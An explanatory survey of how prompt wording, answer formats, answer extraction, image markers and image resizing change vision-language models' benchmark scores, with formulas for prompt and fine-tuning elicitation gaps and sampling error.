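# Elicitation gaps in multimodal benchmarks: how prompts and fine-tuning change what a vision-language model scores

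## What a benchmark score measures and what an elicitation gap is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers compare VLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. This score depends on the prompt as well as the model. The prompt is the text given to the model along with the image, and it contains the question, the answer options and the instructions. Rewording the instructions or relabelling the options from letters to numbers can raise or lower the same model's score.

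Elicitation is the effort to make a model perform as well as it can on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's default score and its score after elicitation. The term is also used for AI agents. The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a research organisation that tests what such agents can do unaided, includes advice on estimating capabilities when elicitation gaps may exist. For a VLM, a single multiple-choice question can show where a gap can arise.

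### From the picture to the language model

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, measured how 61 types of prompt change the scores of ten VLMs. They illustrate the prompts with a question from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of 1,730 multiple-choice questions in 30 subjects. The question is which design element best describes an image, and the options are composition, perspective, balance and shape. Suppose the right answer is C, balance.

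A typical VLM has three parts, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes in the order in which the image passes through them. The vision encoder E turns the image I into a sequence of vectors X. The projector P maps those vectors into the input space of the language model, which gives Z. The language model L takes Z together with the text T and produces the answer:

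X = E(I), Z = P(X), answer = L(T, Z)

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector. Z has the same form, so the language model receives the image as a sequence of "visual tokens" alongside the text.

Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba, follows this plan closely. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its projector is a small two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token. The language model is far larger, with 235 billion parameters in the biggest version. Extra connections also carry vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, giving fine visual detail another path to the language model.

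Detail can get lost at this stage. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896×896-pixel image into 14×14-pixel patches, which makes a 64×64 grid of 4,096 vectors. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to produce a 16×16 grid of 256 visual tokens, so each token represents a 56×56-pixel square. Averaging can blur or erase a small digit or a thin line inside that square. If a benchmark item depends on a detail lost this way, rewording the question will not restore it, but cropping or enlarging the image might. Even a detail that passes through the projector intact may not affect what the language model writes.

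### From the prompt to the score

The evaluator then assembles the prompt. *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) divides a multiple-choice prompt into the question, an instruction, the options, their labels (A, B, C, D), and the marks that separate labels from options and options from each other. There is no standard format, and each benchmark uses its own. The baseline prompt is the one a benchmark uses by default. In Ismithdeen and colleagues' experiments, it ends with the instruction "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." A model that recognises the balance in the picture may still write the word instead of the letter, or choose the wrong option because the layout is unfamiliar or the instruction doesn't let it reason first. In those experiments, changing the prompt's wording and structure changed accuracy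 by as much as 15%.

The language model writes its reply one token at a time, based on the input and the tokens it has already written. The evaluator sets the maximum length of the reply. Rosenthal and colleagues allowed only as many tokens as the option labels need, so a reply that opens with "The best answer is" stops before it reaches the letter. Ismithdeen and colleagues report that GPT-4o occasionally refused to answer, producing a safety disclaimer instead of a letter. Evaluators can avoid free text by comparing the scores (logits) that the model assigns to each option label as the next token and choosing the label with the highest score. This gives every item an answer, but the method is uncommon for VLMs, and Rosenthal and colleagues advise against relying on it alone because it can introduce its own biases.

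Next a program has to find the answer letter in the reply. The extractor of *LEMON* (2026), a benchmark on instructional videos, recognises forms such as "A", "(A)" and "Answer is", and passes looser replies, such as one that begins "I think", to GPT-4o for interpretation. Ismithdeen and colleagues also try pattern matching first, then use GPT-4o mini for the remaining replies. They checked the results by hand for two models on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 image questions. The extracted letter matched what a human reader would infer in 99.7% of cases for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o, so extraction can be almost error-free.

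Scoring code can also reject correct answers because of their format. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of the scoring code that ships with multimodal benchmarks, found that ScienceQA's code accepts only the exact form "The answer is X." The models mostly wrote "The answer is (X)." Accepting both forms raised one Llama model's score from 44.8% to 74.3% on the same stored replies.

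Benchmarks also differ in how they handle unreadable replies. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) counts them as wrong. *AgentVQA* (2026) leaves those questions out of the score. *MRAG-Bench* (2024) records a random option, and the audit found the same fallback in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit that many evaluators share. If a model gives 60 correct replies, 20 wrong ones and 20 unreadable ones on 100 four-option questions, it scores 60% when unreadable replies count as wrong, 65% on average when the program picks a random option for each, and 75% when the program skips them. Changing only the fallback produced no robust change in rankings on the models and benchmarks in the audit, but different fallbacks can still distort comparisons of scores across benchmarks.

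Some models give unreadable replies far more often than others. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, reports a valid answer in an average of 99.33% of replies from proprietary models and 95.07% from open ones, and concludes that formatting is not a meaningful source of failure. The averages support that conclusion, but the figure for Llama-4-Maverick was only 77.14%. If unreadable replies were marked wrong, it could not score above that, however well it handled the images. Rosenthal and colleagues call the share of replies that contain a valid option label "coverage". For two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5, coverage fell to 0% when the options were labelled with numbers. An accuracy of zero then tells us nothing about the model's vision, and readers cannot recognise such cases unless the evaluator reports coverage as well as accuracy.

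### Splits, fine-tuning and chance

Most ways to address these losses require data other than the questions used for scoring, so many benchmarks are divided into splits. The training split is available for training, and the benchmark's makers hold back the test split for scoring. If a model trains on the test questions, its score may reflect memorized answers. Some benchmarks add a validation split, on which evaluators can compare prompts or settings.

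Not every benchmark provides labelled examples for choosing a prompt or training a model. *VisualOverload* (2025), a test of crowded scenes, releases its images and questions but keeps the answers on a server that scores submissions. It has no development split, on the grounds that a decent model should solve the tasks without fine-tuning. This protects the test well, but outside evaluators who need labelled examples have to find or make similar data.

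Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example inputs paired with correct answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. Developers do a great deal of this before releasing a model. The Qwen team used about 1.2 million examples for Qwen3-VL, two thirds of them with images or video. Fine-tuning in an elicitation experiment is an extra round, usually on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of one task.

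A model can get some answers right without being able to solve the questions. Chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, the accuracy of the best constant answer. If C is correct on 40% of the questions, a model that always answers C scores 40%. Even this baseline may be too low for a VLM, because a model can often work out an answer from the text alone. In *VMMU*, models still averaged 51.47% after the researchers removed the visual evidence.

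### The prompt gap and the fine-tuning gap

Write S(M, p) for the accuracy of model M with prompt p on the test split. Let p0 be the baseline prompt, p* the best prompt that the evaluator found using separate data, and M' the same model after fine-tuning on the training split. Then:

Prompt gap = S(M, p*) − S(M, p0)

Fine-tuning gap = S(M', p*) − S(M, p*)

The prompt gap is the part of the elicitation gap that a better prompt closes alone. The fine-tuning gap is the further gain from training. Added together they give S(M', p*) − S(M, p0), the whole elicitation gap. Two invented models show why it helps to keep the parts separate:

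| | S(M, p0) | S(M, p*) | S(M', p*) | Prompt gap | Fine-tuning gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 40% | 65% | 70% | 25 points | 5 points |
| Model 2 | 40% | 43% | 70% | 3 points | 27 points |

Both models start at 40% and end at 70%. When an evaluator says that "only fine-tuning reveals" a skill, they are describing a model like Model 2, which has a small prompt gap and a large fine-tuning gap.

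The claim holds only relative to the prompts the evaluator tried, since p* is the best prompt found and a better one may exist. An evaluator who stops after three prompts will tend to report a smaller prompt gap than one who tries sixty, and will credit fine-tuning with gains that a better prompt could have produced. The word "reveals" also assumes that the model already had the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a gain after fine-tuning does not by itself show whether it did.

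p* has to be chosen on separate data because the best score from many prompts tried on the test split is partly luck. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculated how much luck can contribute. The number of correct answers from a random guesser follows a binomial distribution, so a guesser may score above or below chance. On 100 questions with two options each, the best of ten random guessers scores 57.5% on average. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers to reach the same figure. In their experiments with six small language models, more than a fifth of the best-prompt results that beat ordinary chance failed to beat the best of an equal number of random guessers. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes this advantage. The prompt gap can then be negative, if the prompt that scored best on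 the validation questions does worse than the baseline on the test.

### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen prompt yields a score with some noise in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the makers could have written. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of a score S on n questions is

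SE = sqrt(S(1 − S)/n)

For a model that scores 60% on 1,500 questions, the size of MMStar, the standard error is sqrt(0.6 × 0.4/1,500), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from roughly 57.5% to 62.5%. Running the model again does not measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because the questions stay the same. Ismithdeen and colleagues ran open models three times on the same 1,500 MMStar questions and found a standard deviation below 0.3 points.

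A gap is a difference between two scores, and each has its own error. If the scores came from unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of the difference in this example would be about 1.8 points. Both scores come from the same questions, however, and a question that is hard with one prompt is usually hard with another. Miller recommends computing the difference question by question, which takes advantage of that. With a correlation c between the two sets of answers,

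SE(difference) = sqrt(SE1² + SE2² − 2c × SE1 × SE2)

For two scores near 60% on 1,500 questions, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points when c is 0.5 and 0.8 points when c is 0.8. A 2-point gap between prompts could therefore be noise in the first case and a small but real effect in the second, and readers can't tell from the two accuracies alone which case applies.

The simple formula also assumes that the questions are independent. When a benchmark asks several questions about the same passage or picture, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that correcting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

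### Rescaling between chance and human level

A score of 60% is a modest achievement on two-option questions and a better one on ten-option questions. To compare benchmarks, an evaluator can rescale the score S between the chance level r and the human level h:

Rescaled score = (S − r)/(h − r)

A model at chance gets 0 and a model at human level gets 1. If people score 90%, a model that scores 60% gets 0.54 on four-option questions and 0.25 on two-option questions. Published benchmarks often set h to 1, which replaces human accuracy with perfect accuracy. *AesTest* (2025), which covers judgements about photographs, does this, as does *MuseBench* (2026), which covers audiovisual arts. The number of options varies in *MuseBench*, and it applies the formula to each question separately. A correct answer then scores 1, and a wrong answer scores −1/3 with four options and −1 with two.

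A gap between two scores can be rescaled the same way by dividing it by h − r, because the chance level cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A 5-point prompt gap is 8% of the distance from chance to human level in the four-option example and 12.5% in the two-option one.

Human levels are often less precise than model scores, because people are expensive to test. For *AesTest*, ten amateurs and five professional photographers answered a random sample of 100 questions. At 85% accuracy, the standard error on 100 questions is about 3.6 points, nearly three times that of the model in the MMStar example, and this uncertainty carries over to every score that uses h.

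## How prompt wording, answer format and image markers change scores

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when the prompt changes but the task does not. Ismithdeen and colleagues measured it by keeping the questions, options and images the same and varying the text around them. Their 61 prompt types fall into 15 categories, including option layout, spelling mistakes, length, step-by-step reasoning, personas, penalties and rewards. They gave these prompts, without worked examples, to eight open models and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions came from MMStar, MMMU-Pro and MVBench, which has 4,000 multiple-choice questions about videos. Two of the open models were tested only on MMStar.

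For the open models, scores varied by less than 0.3 points between repeated runs, which explains very little of the swings of up to 15%. The researchers did not repeat the runs for the two proprietary models. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0 and expected identical answers each time. Later evidence suggests that this expectation is only roughly correct. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro the same medical image questions six times each at temperature 0. Its answer changed at least once on 3% of the questions, compared with 10% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

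### Sixty-one prompts and ten models

Ismithdeen and colleagues summarise each model's scores with a trimmed mean, which keeps a few disastrous prompts from dominating the average. They sort the N scores from X1 to XN, drop the k lowest and the k highest, where k is 10% of N rounded to a whole number, and average the rest:

Trimmed mean = (X(k+1) + … + X(N−k)) / (N − 2k)

With 61 prompts, k is 6 and the mean covers the middle 49 scores. To compare prompts across models and benchmarks, they also express each score X relative to the baseline score Xb:

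Relative accuracy = 100 × X/Xb

Relative change = 100 × (X − Xb)/Xb

Changes in score look larger in relative terms than in points. GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMMU-Pro with the baseline prompt, and its trimmed mean was 57.8%, which is 4.3 points higher, or 8% in relative terms. The table lists the baseline score and then the trimmed mean for five of the ten models.

| Model | MMStar | MMMU-Pro | MVBench |
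| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 50.0 / 43.6 | 36.6 / 33.1 | 60.6 / 58.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 61.5 / 60.5 | 43.1 / 43.0 | 56.5 / 56.6 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.5 / 67.2 | 59.3 / 57.9 | 70.8 / 71.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 / 55.5 | 53.5 / 57.8 | 59.0 / 60.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.5 / 53.3 | 58.3 / 57.0 | 52.2 / 53.4 |

With the baseline prompt, the open models score above their trimmed mean in every case except LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2.5-38B on MVBench, where the differences are tiny. The proprietary models usually do better with other prompts, although Gemini 1.5 Pro does better with the baseline on MMMU-Pro. The proprietary models' MVBench results are weak evidence because API costs limited that test to 100 videos, so GPT-4o's 1.8-point difference amounts to fewer than two videos.

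The choice between the two columns affects which model scores higher. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro leads GPT-4o by 4.8 points with the baseline prompt and trails it by 0.8 on the trimmed mean. InternVL2.5-38B's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 5.8 points to 0.1.

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to prompts than open ones. They called a prompt category highly sensitive for a model if the standard deviation of the model's scores within that category exceeded 0.78, the median over all models and categories. All 15 categories were highly sensitive for both proprietary models, but only six were for at least five of the eight open models. The typical open model fits this conclusion, but InternVL2.5-1B's trimmed mean on MMStar is 6.4 points below its baseline, a larger shift than any of GPT-4o's. The researchers also left out scores below 80% of the baseline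 as extreme cases when they averaged each prompt's effect over the open models, which makes these models look steadier than they were.

### Changes that keep the task and changes that alter it

A lower score with a new prompt counts as prompt sensitivity only if the new prompt poses the same task. Several of the changes that researchers have tested do not, or do so only in part:

| Change | Is it still the same task? |
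| --- | --- |
| Rewording the instruction | Yes |
| Allowing room to reason | Yes, but with more working |
| Asking for JSON instead of a letter | The question is the same, with a formatting task added |
| Relabelling or reordering the options | Yes, unless the text refers to a label or position |
| Allowing any number of correct options | No |
| Adding a false clue or an order to be careless | No |
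| Changing the colour or size of a marker in the image | Yes |
| Shrinking the image | The question is the same, but the visible detail is not |

One of Ismithdeen and colleagues' prompts instructs the model to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details and makes frequent mistakes. With this prompt, the two proprietary models' accuracy fell by about 50% relative to the baseline. From a baseline near 53%, that would leave about 27%, barely above the 25% expected by chance on four-option questions. The 15% headline figure evidently excludes this prompt. Because the models were following the instruction, the fall shows instruction-following and doesn't measure their visual ability.

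Another prompt tells the model that there is a 25% chance that the answer is A. This is the same as random guessing on a four-option question, so a careful reader could ignore it. Ismithdeen and colleagues still class it as a misleading hint, and they found that such prompts lower the accuracy of open models. A drop in accuracy with this prompt is harder to interpret than one with the careless-student prompt, because the hint contains nothing false but strongly suggests that A deserves special attention.

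*DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2025) considers how each of its changes affects difficulty. The benchmark covers counting, spatial order, common sense, culture and "trick" questions built from mistakes in image descriptions by GPT-4 and Gemini. Normally one of four options is correct. In a harder version any number may be correct, including none, which gives 16 possible answers and lowers the chance level from 25% to 6.25%. On counting questions, human accuracy fell from 92% in the normal version to 86% on the harder version's questions that still had exactly one correct option. Under the same two conditions, the accuracy of the open model LLaVA 1.6 fell from 42.0% to 29.3%.

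In the harder version, LLaVA 1.6 and Idefics2, another open model, nearly always marked at least one option, and both scored 0% on counting questions where no option was correct. People scored 77%. When Sterz and colleagues asked for the answers in JSON, a structured data format, Idefics2's score on those questions rose to 100%. It could not produce JSON at all, so the perfect score presumably came from treating its failed replies as a choice of none of the options.

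### Instructions and room to reason

Among the prompts that keep the task the same, Ismithdeen and colleagues found that open models did best with short, plain ones. Headings such as "Question" and "Options" helped, as did putting the instruction before the question. Very terse prompts lowered scores, as did long descriptions, bad grammar and JSON or Markdown layouts. For the proprietary models, most of the 61 prompts beat the baseline. Mentioning rewards or penalties raised their scores, while telling them to outperform a competitor lowered them. These averages don't show why the two groups respond differently.

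The prompting advice from Ismithdeen and colleagues does not always match their average results. They recommend telling open models to focus strictly on the image, yet those models scored slightly below the baseline with that prompt. They describe proprietary models as robust to poor grammar and formatting, but one of the five prompts of that kind is among the few that lowered those models' accuracy. Evaluators could still include these prompts among those they test.

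The baseline prompt asks for the option letter "directly", which discourages a model from writing out its reasoning first. Ismithdeen and colleagues report that letting the proprietary models reason significantly improved their accuracy, and that limiting the reply to a letter could lower it. The word "directly" may therefore account for part of GPT-4o's deficit at baseline.

They conclude that step-by-step reasoning does not help open models. Their example prompt is a weak test of this, because it tells the model to think step by step and then respond with only the letter, which leaves no room for written reasoning. The finding shows that the phrase "think step by step" does not help these models on its own, but not how they would score with a few hundred tokens of working.

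Prompts that contain the same information can give different scores. Sterz and colleagues wrote three such prompts: a standard exam-style prompt, one that asks the model to imagine being a student for whom correct answers are crucial, and a factual description of the task. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 71.6% on spatial-order questions, with a standard deviation of 11 points across the three prompts. GPT-4's standard deviation on the same questions was 2 points. Three prompts are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but a difference this large is hard to explain by that alone.

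Question wording also affects scores. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025) added modifiers to human-written questions about images. The modifiers broke the usual norms of cooperative conversation. People can generally work around such violations with some extra effort, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash all did consistently worse on the modified questions. The researchers call these results initial.

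### The form of the answer

Sterz and colleagues asked for the same answers as a letter and as JSON, and gave an example of the JSON format so that someone who had never seen it could follow. The effect depended on the model. These are the average scores on their culture questions:

| Model | Letter | JSON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 72.2% | 51.9% |
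| Idefics2 | 78.8% | 0.0% |

Idefics2 could interpret the pictures well enough to match GPT-4 when it only had to answer with a letter. On a benchmark that accepted only JSON answers, it would have looked completely incapable. Sterz and colleagues say this is because LLaVA 1.6 and Idefics2 learned during training to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter.

They then tried three more unusual formats: a comma-separated table, a list of the wrong options, and any English word that starts with the right letter. LLaVA 1.6 and Idefics2 scored zero on all three. GPT-4 got its best scores in three of the five categories with the comma-separated format, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did badly with it. Both models scored lower with the other two formats. Listing the wrong options is logically equivalent to choosing the right one, but it takes an extra step, so some of the drop with that format may reflect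 a harder task.

Faulty answer extraction could produce differences like these. To check, Sterz and colleagues read 50 of Gemini's replies that their program had marked wrong and found that only three were right. Gemini averaged about 68% over the five categories when it answered with letters, so correcting extraction errors at that rate would raise its average by roughly 2 points.

### Labels and punctuation

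Rosenthal and colleagues changed even smaller details. They combined four kinds of label (A, a, 1 or I), four ways to set off the label (a colon, a dot, one bracket or two) and three ways to separate the options (a line break, a comma or a semicolon), which gave 48 formats. Seven models answered questions from five datasets in every format, with the options rotated so that a preference for one position would not distort the results. The study included 6,807,192 question-level evaluations.

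On A-OKVQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, the open model LLaVA-OneVision ranked second from last with one answer format and first with another, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between the two. One format had lowercase labels in double brackets, with the options on separate lines. The other had uppercase labels followed by dots, with commas between the options.

Some models' scores varied far less than others'. Rosenthal and colleagues compared the average score for each choice of label or punctuation with the model's overall average on the same dataset. Gemma 3 stayed within 1 point of its overall average and Qwen2.5-VL within 3, and both gave a valid label in every reply. Phi-3.5 fell as much as 59 points below its average and LLaVA-1.5 as much as 48, partly because neither gave a valid label when the options were numbered. Accuracy still varied when the researchers kept only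 the cases with at least 75% valid replies, though that threshold is rather loose because up to a quarter of the replies could still be unusable.

A statistical model fitted across all models and datasets estimated the effect of each detail, allowing for differences in ability and difficulty. The baseline format used lowercase letters with one bracket, separated by commas. Changing the letters to numbers lowered scores by 10 points, changing them to uppercase raised scores by 6, and using double brackets lowered scores by 5. The mark between the options made little difference.

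The result for double brackets conflicts with Ismithdeen and colleagues' finding that labels such as "(A)" help open models. The way each team read the replies may explain the conflict. Under Rosenthal and colleagues' tight token limit, a model that copied the brackets could run out of tokens before it reached the letter, and they did find fewer valid replies with double brackets for most models. Ismithdeen and colleagues searched longer replies for the letter and would have accepted "(A)". The same label can therefore help a model read the options and still lower its score.

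Changing the answer format can lower a model's accuracy even on questions where it is confident in the right answer. Rosenthal and colleagues ranked questions by the score (logit) that the model gave the correct label in the dataset's standard format, then compared the top 20%, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%. For LLaVA-OneVision on V*Bench, a test with high-resolution images, format changes lowered accuracy by similar amounts in all three groups. For Qwen2-VL, the top group lost the most. This is less surprising than it looks, because a model has few correct answers to lose among questions where it gave the correct label a low score.

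They also tried three published methods for correcting biases in multiple-choice tests. None put more than three of the seven models in the rank each held on average over the 48 formats.

The text of the options can matter as much as their labels. Sterz and colleagues made three sets of options for each question and counted the question as correct only if the model got all three right. For counting questions, the right number stayed the same, but one set might offer "3" and another "there are 3". When they picked LLaVA 1.6's answer from the scores it gave to each letter, its accuracy fell from 45.2% on a single set to 11.6% on all three. If the model had answered consistently across the sets, it would have stayed near 45%. If its three answers had been independent of each other, it would have scored about 9% (0.452³), close to its actual result.

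### The order of options, images and text

Paruchuri and colleagues tested order on more recent models. Between 4 and 25 May 2026 they gave 18 VLMs the same material in up to six different orders and recorded how often the answer changed:

Flip rate = questions with more than one distinct answer / all questions

When they reordered the options they compared the content of the chosen option, so a model that followed the right answer from B to D did not count as flipping. They also shuffled text passages, retrieved documents, sets of images, and mixtures of text and images. Some flip rates from the 12 datasets are:

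| Model | Options | Sets of images | Mixed text and images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 10% | 25% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 13% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 26% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% | 35% | 84% |
| Mean of all 18 models | 36% | 24% | 50% |

Every model changed some of its answers when the order changed. Stronger models did so less often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average rate across the five kinds of reordering, at 13.4%. Two of the three datasets in the options column have no images, so that column mostly reflects text-only questions. The third, MathVision, contains math problems with pictures. In a smaller test on MathVision, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 29% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash on 35%.

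To test the effect of image order, the researchers removed questions that referred to an image by its position, as in "the second image", because shuffling the images changes the right answer. This removed 52 of the 70 questions in one dataset, Mantis-Eval, leaving 18. The results for sets of images come mainly from 195 questions in the medical dataset MedFrameQA.

Some flips would have happened without any reordering. Paruchuri and colleagues estimated how many by repeating the same order six times and subtracting:

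Excess due to order = flip rate with different orders − flip rate with the same order

On MedFrameQA, this gives 7 points (10% − 3%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 points (14% − 10%) for Gemini 3 Flash, so most of Flash's instability on these images was random variation. The researchers ran this control, at temperature 0, only on the two Gemini models, so the other models' flip rates in the table contain an unknown amount of noise.

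A flip can also leave the score unchanged or raise it, since the answer may change from one wrong option to another or from wrong to right. In tests on the Gemini models, a single pass gave an average accuracy of 62.9%. Always taking the worst order would have given 58.0%, and always taking the best 67.4%, but real evaluations cannot choose the order with the answers in hand. Order therefore matters less for these models' average accuracy than the flip rates might suggest, though it matters more to someone who relies on a single answer.

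Better prompts reduced flips on only some benchmarks. Paruchuri and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. This cut flips from 30% to 18% on difficult text-based medical questions, but made no difference for either Gemini model on MathVision. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens reduced its flips on the medical questions from 41% to 28%.

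Benchmarks also rarely discuss where the image is placed relative to the text. *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?* (2026) found that the predictions of fourteen models on three benchmarks depended on this placement and on the order of the answer options. Gan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Model* that VLMs do far worse when the image comes after the text than when it comes first. An evaluator who puts the question before the image may therefore lower the score, even if the wording stays the same.

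### Markers drawn on the image

Some benchmarks put part of the question into the picture. One is BLINK, which tests judgements that people make at a glance. In its relative-depth task, two points in a photograph are labelled A and B, and the model has to decide which is closer to the camera. In another task, the model has to find the point in a second image that matches a marked point in the first, such as the same part of an object. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, redrew the markers in 16 styles and tested nine VLMs. Their default was a small red circle with the label above it. The alternatives changed the colour, shape and size of the marker, or the size, position and wording of its label.

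Changing only the markers on the same images and questions changed accuracy by as much as 21%, depending on the model and the dataset. The changes were usually smaller on larger datasets, but were often still enough to reorder the models. On a bigger relative-depth test that Feng and colleagues built, Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with blue ones. On the point-matching task, smaller labels lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by more than 10% and moved it from third place to sixth. On average, marker size and label position mattered more than colour or shape, though no style was best for every model.

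The researchers showed how someone could exploit this with InternVL3-8B, a small open model, on BLINK's relative-depth task:

| Marker | InternVL3-8B | Rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 76.47% | 4 | 77.65% | 2 |
| Square | 63.53% | 8 | 84.71% | 2 |
| Larger label text | 77.65% | 3 | 76.47% | 5 |

According to the paper's introduction, the square marker lifted InternVL3-8B above Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the paper's results show the opposite. All these scores are multiples of 1/85, so each question appears to be worth about 1.2 points. With larger label text, InternVL3-8B answered one more question correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro one fewer, which was enough to swap their order. The square marker had a much larger effect, with InternVL3-8B answering 11 fewer questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro six more.

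With so few questions, chance could reorder models even if the markers stayed the same. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from their larger datasets and found that the rankings changed from set to set. The difficulty of the tasks adds to this variation, because the standard error is largest for scores near 50%.

To separate the effect of the markers from this noise, they compared both styles on the same resampled questions and checked whether the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Every model had at least one style that differed significantly from the default. This is weak evidence by itself because, unless the test corrects for the number of comparisons, 16 comparisons at the 5% level would produce an average of 0.8 false alarms per model even if markers had no effect. Drops of more than 10% on the larger datasets are more convincing.

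JPEG compression also changed how models ranked, though the loss was largely invisible to people. When Feng and colleagues saved the images at different compression levels, down to a quality of 70, the models' ranks on BLINK's relative-depth task moved considerably. Only one ranking changed on MME, a more conventional benchmark. BLINK is small and several of its scores are close together, so a handful of altered answers could account for much of the movement there.

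### Shrinking the image

In some cases a change to the image helps when changes to the text do not. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, generated 112 pictures that each hide a word or an object in an ordinary scene, such as a city street. People can find it by squinting or by looking from further away. Eleven VLMs, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to name the hidden content. Li and colleagues tried several ways of asking before they changed the images:

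| Method | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking directly | 0% | 5.36% |
| Naming the answer and asking whether it is there | 0% | 10.71% |
| Telling the model to zoom or adjust the contrast | 0% | 5.36% |
| Showing worked examples | 0% | 5.36% |
| Shrinking the image to 32–128 pixels | 91.07% | 100% |

The 56 images with hidden text and the 56 with hidden objects are scored separately. The best result from a hint was six of the 56 objects. After the images were shrunk, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-72B found all the hidden text and objects. The abstract's figure of over 99% accuracy is slightly too high for the models as a whole, since the average across all of them and both kinds of image is about 97.6%.

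These models recognised the hidden content in smaller images without further training, but an evaluator who had tried only verbal prompts would probably have concluded that they couldn't. The gain is part of the elicitation gap but falls outside both the prompt gap and the fine-tuning gap, because the text and the model's weights stayed the same. It doesn't show that the models can find hidden content unaided, because Li and colleagues chose to shrink the images and did the resizing themselves.

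Chance is an implausible explanation for an effect this large, but the experiment leaves some doubts. Li and colleagues describe no control images without hidden content, which would show how often a model claims to see something that is not there. They give the model a hint when it fails the direct question, and it is unclear whether the scores for shrunken images include answers given after a hint. If they do, a model could earn credit by agreeing that the word named in the hint is present. They also chose the range of 32 to 128 pixels after testing five models on a single picture that hid the words "New York".

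Other simple changes to the image helped much less than shrinking it. On the "New York" picture, darkening the image and raising its contrast helped none of the five models, and a combination of edge detection, colour separation and contrast correction helped only one. Shrinking works on these pictures because the hidden shape is large and the scene covering it is made of fine detail. If a question is about fine detail, shrinking the image could remove the information needed to answer it.

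## Why a prompt helps one model and hurts another

*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) reports a video test in which Kimi K2.6 scored 0.334 on visual questions and Gemini scored 0.307. With a prompt that had the same meaning but different wording and structure, Gemini's score barely changed, to 0.306, while Kimi's fell by almost a quarter, to 0.256, putting it behind Gemini.

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why the same prompt can help one model and hurt another. Models may differ in how closely they follow instructions, which prompts they were trained on, how much they reason before answering, and which answer they give by default. Experiments on VLMs support the explanations based on training prompts and default answers. The best test of the reasoning explanation used text models, and the instruction-following explanation is still mostly conjecture.

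### How closely a model follows instructions

Ismithdeen and colleagues found that proprietary models were more sensitive to prompts than open ones. They attribute this to more thorough instruction tuning, which is training on instructions paired with good responses. A model that follows instructions more closely would react more to changes in their wording. But they compared finished models, so they could not separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of size, training data or other differences between the two groups.

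In *TP-EVAL*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) use the same trait to explain the opposite result. They observed that DeepSeek-VL-7B followed instructions well and suggest that this made it more robust to changes in the prompt.

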